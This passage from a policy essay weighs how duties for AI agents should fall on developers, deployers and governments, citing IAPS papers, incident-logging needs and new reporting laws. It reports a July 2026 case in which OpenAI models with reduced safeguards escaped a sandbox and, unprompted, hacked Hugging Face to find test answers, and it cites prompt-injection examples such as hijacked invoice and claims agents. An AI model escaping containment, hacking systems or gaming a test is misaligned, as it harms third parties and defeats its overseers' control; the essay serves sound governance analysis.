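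Developers can reply that they don't know where their models will be used or which tools other people will attach. The company that trained the furniture maker's model could not have tested a payment rule that did not exist yet. If it had to answer for every loss, it might forbid payments or sell only to customers large enough to supervise. According to Wallsten and Lam, ACT, an association of app companies, warned NIST that guidance written with the largest firms in mind could shut out small developers. This is a good argument against making developers guarantee results, but a much weaker one against requiring them to test for known attacks, publish what they find and tell customers when a model changes.

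One argument for placing duties on deployers is that they choose what the agent does. The furniture maker let an agent pay its bills, set the agent's spending limit, decided when a clerk had to approve a payment and kept the savings. An injured customer can also identify the deployer more easily than any other party. If deployers pay for failures, they have a reason to buy safer agents, which gives developers a commercial reason to build them. Deployers can also insist on the controls that are needed outside the model.

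However, deployers can only use controls that are within their reach. IMDA acknowledges that agents from outside suppliers are difficult to observe and control, and a small travel agency has little hope of renegotiating a large developer's terms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* shows how the problem grows across three settings:

- One organisation governs all the agents and can change any of them.
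- Several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and none of them can control the whole.
- Agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority exists and some risks fall to no existing actor.

A duty on the deployer works better for harm caused by an agent inside one company than for harm that emerges from interactions among many companies' agents. Deployers can still refuse to use an agent or give it less to do. That gets harder as their competitors automate, but having the choice justifies making them answer to their own customers, even when a supplier caused the fault. The supplier should still be open to a later claim.

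### The records that fault depends on

A deployer can make that later claim only if it can show what the supplier did wrong, and public information is rarely enough to show this. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 leading agents, found that most developers share little about safety and evaluations. Ezell and colleagues add that public incident databases rely on news stories and voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive evidence such as a model's written reasoning.

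They borrow from the way aviation investigators trace accidents and look for three kinds of cause. System factors come from how people trained and built the agent. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information that the agent received. "Cognitive errors" are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, and the term does not imply a human-like mind. To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools. In the invoice case, the evidence would be spread across several companies:

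| Question | Record that could answer it | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Did the small print reach the model, and what did the model do with it? | The model's inputs, written reasoning and outputs | Model developer, software firm or furniture maker |
| Did the check count single payments or the whole invoice? | Scaffolding code and its logs | Software firm |
| Had the model changed shortly before the fraud? | Version numbers and change logs | Model developer |
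| What could the payment tool do, and what did it do? | Permissions, payment requests and error messages | Software firm, furniture maker and bank |

These records would show what caused the loss, but a court would still have to decide what each company should have done, such as whether a competent software firm would have counted the whole invoice. The model's written reasoning is not fully reliable evidence, because it does not always match the process that led to the action. Investigators may have to rerun the incident, which requires the same model version and settings.

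The evidence may be deleted before anyone looks for it. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. If the furniture maker found the fraud in a quarterly audit, the developer could already have deleted its copy. Anthropic and OpenAI also have agreements with some approved customers to store nothing by default.

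Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if someone needs to investigate. The initial period could be longer for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. Incident reports could contain redacted logs, and investigators could ask for the full versions. This reduces the conflict with privacy that IAPS identified, but someone could still steal or misuse the full logs.

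Someone also has to recognise that an incident has occurred. Wallsten and Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing US definitions of an incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The furniture maker's agent had permission to make each $4,900 payment, so a security team that looked only for unauthorised access might find nothing to investigate.

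## Which duties has IAPS proposed since the guide?

In 2025 IAPS mostly described who was in a position to safeguard agents. In its 2026 papers it recommends what particular organisations should do, and occasionally what the law should require of them. Most of these duties would fall on the companies that train the most capable models and on the governments that would set standards and receive reports. IAPS gives much less attention to the travel agency, the furniture maker and the software firms behind their agents.

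After OpenAI's models hacked another company in July 2026, IAPS gathered many of these proposals in a memo for policymakers, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It reduced the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model to see their full abilities, and it ran them in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out, went online and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face to look for the task's answers instead of solving it as intended.

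| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 July | The models leave the test environment |
| 11–13 July | They attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 18 or 19 July | OpenAI finds evidence of the escape |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Arnold and Llerena (2026) give the date of Hugging Face's disclosure in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI. The known damage was limited. The models reached some internal datasets and service credentials, according to *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Hugging Face revoked the credentials, repaired the flaws and informed law enforcement.

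Covino and colleagues call this the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and attacking it from start to finish against its developer's intentions. People had directed an earlier espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. Claude Mythos Preview had also escaped a sandbox, but a simulated user had told it to, and it did not then hack anyone.

How much the incident reveals about the models depends on facts that were not public when Arnold and Llerena wrote, such as how strong the sandbox was and what the prompts encouraged. The models' behaviour would be more worrying if the sandbox was strong, while a weak sandbox would point to a failure of control, but OpenAI was responsible for both the sandbox and the models' behaviour.

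### One company in every role

The guide assigns responsibility for alignment mostly to the developer and for control mostly to the deployer. The booking agent's developer and deployer are different companies, so each has some reason to check the other. The travel agency can try the agent before buying it, restrict what it does, or switch to a competitor's.

When OpenAI deploys its own model internally, it is the model developer, the agent builder, the deployer and the user. There is no outside customer who might ask for logs or refuse a risky product, and the staff who should enforce the limits work for the company that wants the results. In July, the first effective check came from Hugging Face, which had no role in the test and had not agreed to one.

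IAPS had already written about this in April 2026. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, give three reasons to treat internal models separately:

- They often have access to sensitive systems, including those that train and test the company's next models.
- Few outsiders examine them, and a model that the company never releases may miss the outside testing that comes with a launch.
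- They are usually the company's most capable models. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, and Anthropic had an early Mythos Preview in use from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it.

Staff may also use versions without the usual safety filters. CNAS estimates that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Delaney and colleagues think the gap could widen, because a company whose model speeds up AI research may hold it back to avoid helping competitors.

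### What the memo asks, and of whom

IAPS groups the memo's recommendations by policy goal. Sorted by who would have to do the work, the main ones look like this:

| Actor | What IAPS wants it to do |
|---|---|
| Model developers | Report risks and incidents from internal deployment; make a safety case for high-stakes deployment |
| Model and cloud providers | Share information about hostile agents through a new exchange; send security alerts in a common format |
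| Organisations whose agents deal with critical infrastructure | Give those agents persistent, verifiable identifiers |
| Government | Set the standards; receive and check reports; get capable models to defenders; fund testing |

These requests differ in strength. Covino and colleagues call most plainly for a legal duty when they ask government to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Elsewhere in the memo they use softer verbs, saying government should "promote" the alert format, "support" the identifiers and "facilitate" the exchange.

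IAPS wants incident-reporting protocols that settle what a report contains, who receives it and when, but it does not explicitly say that Congress should make reporting mandatory. CNAS does, and points to the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026. Both groups would also extend Executive Order 14409, a federal framework for advanced models, to cover internal deployment. IAPS describes that framework as voluntary, so extending it would not by itself require developers to do anything.

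Government's duties include having enough staff to read what it receives. CNAS puts the annual budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main US government body for expertise on advanced AI, at roughly $10 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has about $88 million. Even if a developer filed an excellent safety case, the US government could have nobody with time to challenge it.

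Hugging Face reported that restrictions on leading commercial models had hindered its defence during the incident. IAPS therefore recommends that federal agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure have access to models with strong cyber abilities. This would make developers' job harder, because they would have to refuse attackers while helping defenders who make similar requests.

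### Why the law probably did not require a report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident". Covino and colleagues conclude that the July incident probably falls below the laws' thresholds. Arnold and Llerena are slightly more cautious, saying the laws arguably did not require a report.

The three laws define the term identically and list four kinds of incident. Three of them require actual harm, and the highest threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That leaves incidents in which a model deceives its developer, for which three conditions must all hold:

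- **The model used deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring.** This is debatable. The models cheated on a test and bypassed restrictions, but they may simply have used every means available, and nobody outside knew whether they had tried to hide it.
- **It did so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.** This is arguably true. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, but as far as Arnold and Llerena know, it had not planned for an attack on a real company.
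- **The incident showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.** This is the hardest to satisfy, because the incident injured nobody and cost little.

A company that doubts any one of these can justify not reporting. Even when an incident is reportable, the company has to provide little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena also object that the test is circular, because a company may have to investigate whether its model was deceptive before it knows whether to report, and one purpose of reporting is to find that out. They would instead have companies report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as cyberattacks, or that expose a security failure. The July incident would meet all three criteria.

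### What a developer would have to show

SB 53 and RAISE also require developers to report on risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes these reports as confidential. The laws let companies decide most of what the reports contain, so Delaney and colleagues wrote a common standard that would also fit the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. They place the duty on the developer and wrote the paper mainly for developers' evaluation and safety teams.

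IAPS asks the developer to consider two dangers: a model that misbehaves on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who misuses or steals a model. For each, the developer looks at means, motive and opportunity. A model has the means if it can do the harm without being caught. Evidence of motive includes cheating in tests and earlier misbehaviour. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and how well the company monitors it.

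In a safety case for the July test, OpenAI could hardly have argued that its models lacked the means to cause harm, because it was running capable models with reduced safeguards and asking them to hack. It would have had to rely largely on the argument that the sandbox left them no opportunity. Delaney and colleagues say such arguments are strongest when the company regularly attacks its own controls to test them.

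A developer would have to provide a new report within 14 days when it started using a system riskier than any it had released and its earlier safety case no longer held. A serious, unforeseen incident should also prompt a new safety case, and quarterly reports would show how small changes had added up. If the 14 days had run from 19 July, OpenAI would have had to update the regulator by 2 August. However, a deadline doesn't help while a company is unaware of the incident, and OpenAI was unaware of it for more than a week.

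The standard requires a developer to show only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems and other tools already available to the public. This baseline is practical, because zero risk is impossible, but its weakness is that the standard becomes less strict as public models become more dangerous.

The developer also writes the report about itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges that outsiders without access to the models can hardly verify a company's disclosures, and that SB 53 does not directly require outside evaluation. Even so, in 2026 METR assessed the risks of internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which had let it examine their strongest internal models. IAPS has since proposed contract terms for independent evaluators who work inside AI companies, arguing that their credibility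 depends on what the contract lets them do. It also wants developers to report regularly on how well they can still monitor a model's written reasoning.

### Identifiers for agents

*Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, May 2026) recommends that governments require or subsidise agent IDs in critical infrastructure, starting with sectors such as healthcare and finance. These sectors already have regulators and are large enough to push their suppliers into adopting IDs. The proposal is firmer than the guide's, which presented IDs as one option among many.

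The agent's provider would issue the ID, which needs a lasting identifier, a description of the agent and a registry where others can check both. The description can name the developer, the host and whoever authorised the agent. A hospital or bank that the agent contacts would demand the ID and act on it.

In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital registers an agent that submits insurance claims. An insurer checks the agent's ID and lets it in, but the agent then requests a patient's past records, which its registration does not cover. The insurer blocks the agent and calls the hospital, where staff discover that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent. The insurer could not have found the cause alone, and the hospital might not have noticed the problem without the call.

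Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who run their own models will mostly carry no ID, and that an agent working through an ordinary browser can look like a person. IDs would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since models that had escaped a sandbox had no reason to identify themselves. The lack of an ID could still have marked their traffic as suspicious, but only if most legitimate agents carried one.

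### What remains for ordinary deployers and agent builders

Mittelsteadt and colleagues list the actors responsible for each of their 12 recommendations. They name governments in nine, and AI companies, cloud providers and similar firms in several. They don't list ordinary deployers or agent builders as separate categories, but a deployer is included if it runs critical infrastructure or defends a network.

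The furniture maker would still have indirect duties if its bank demanded IDs. It would have to register its payment agent, state what the agent may do and respond when the bank noticed something odd. The software firm would have to make the agent present its ID with each request. These steps would not have stopped the invoice fraud, because the agent's declared role would have included paying suppliers.

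The bank couldn't have checked the software firm's work either. The firm's faulty payment check was in the code surrounding the model. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, current proposals are better at verifying who issued or operates an agent than at verifying what that code is or which tools the agent uses.

In a report on agents as insider threats, IAPS suggests honeypots, decoys that catch unauthorised actions, which a deployer could use inside its own systems. The furniture maker might plant a fake payroll file that no honest purchasing task requires, and suspend any agent that opens it. But IAPS presents honeypots as a promising strategy that needs more research, so they are closer to the guide's options than to a duty.

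The broader policy papers also concentrate on the most powerful systems. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* is a six-month agenda for the executive branch. In *Priorities for Frontier AI Policy*, IAPS calls for rules that cover the most powerful systems "across their full lifecycle". That would naturally include internal use, and it would put most of the burden on the few companies able to build such systems. There are good reasons to start with these companies, whose failures could harm people who never chose to use their products. But a deployer will learn more about setting a payment limit from Singapore's guidance than from IAPS's 2026 papers.

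### The White House deadlines

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced deadlines for commitments by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all signed its September accord on AI. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each must also announce by then how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027 minimum internal standards for those controls are due, and each company will aim for an independent board committee to review its compliance.

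The controls address the kind of failure that occurred in July, since they are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The external auditor also partly provides the independent verification that IAPS wants. The duties apply to developers, who would also bear most of the duties that IAPS proposes.

But the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The minimum standards are internal, whereas IAPS wants a common standard that lets government compare companies. The dated commitments also don't include a safety case before a high-stakes deployment or a report to government after an incident. If another company's models escaped in February 2027 and caused as little damage, the public might again find out only if the victim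 noticed and spoke up.
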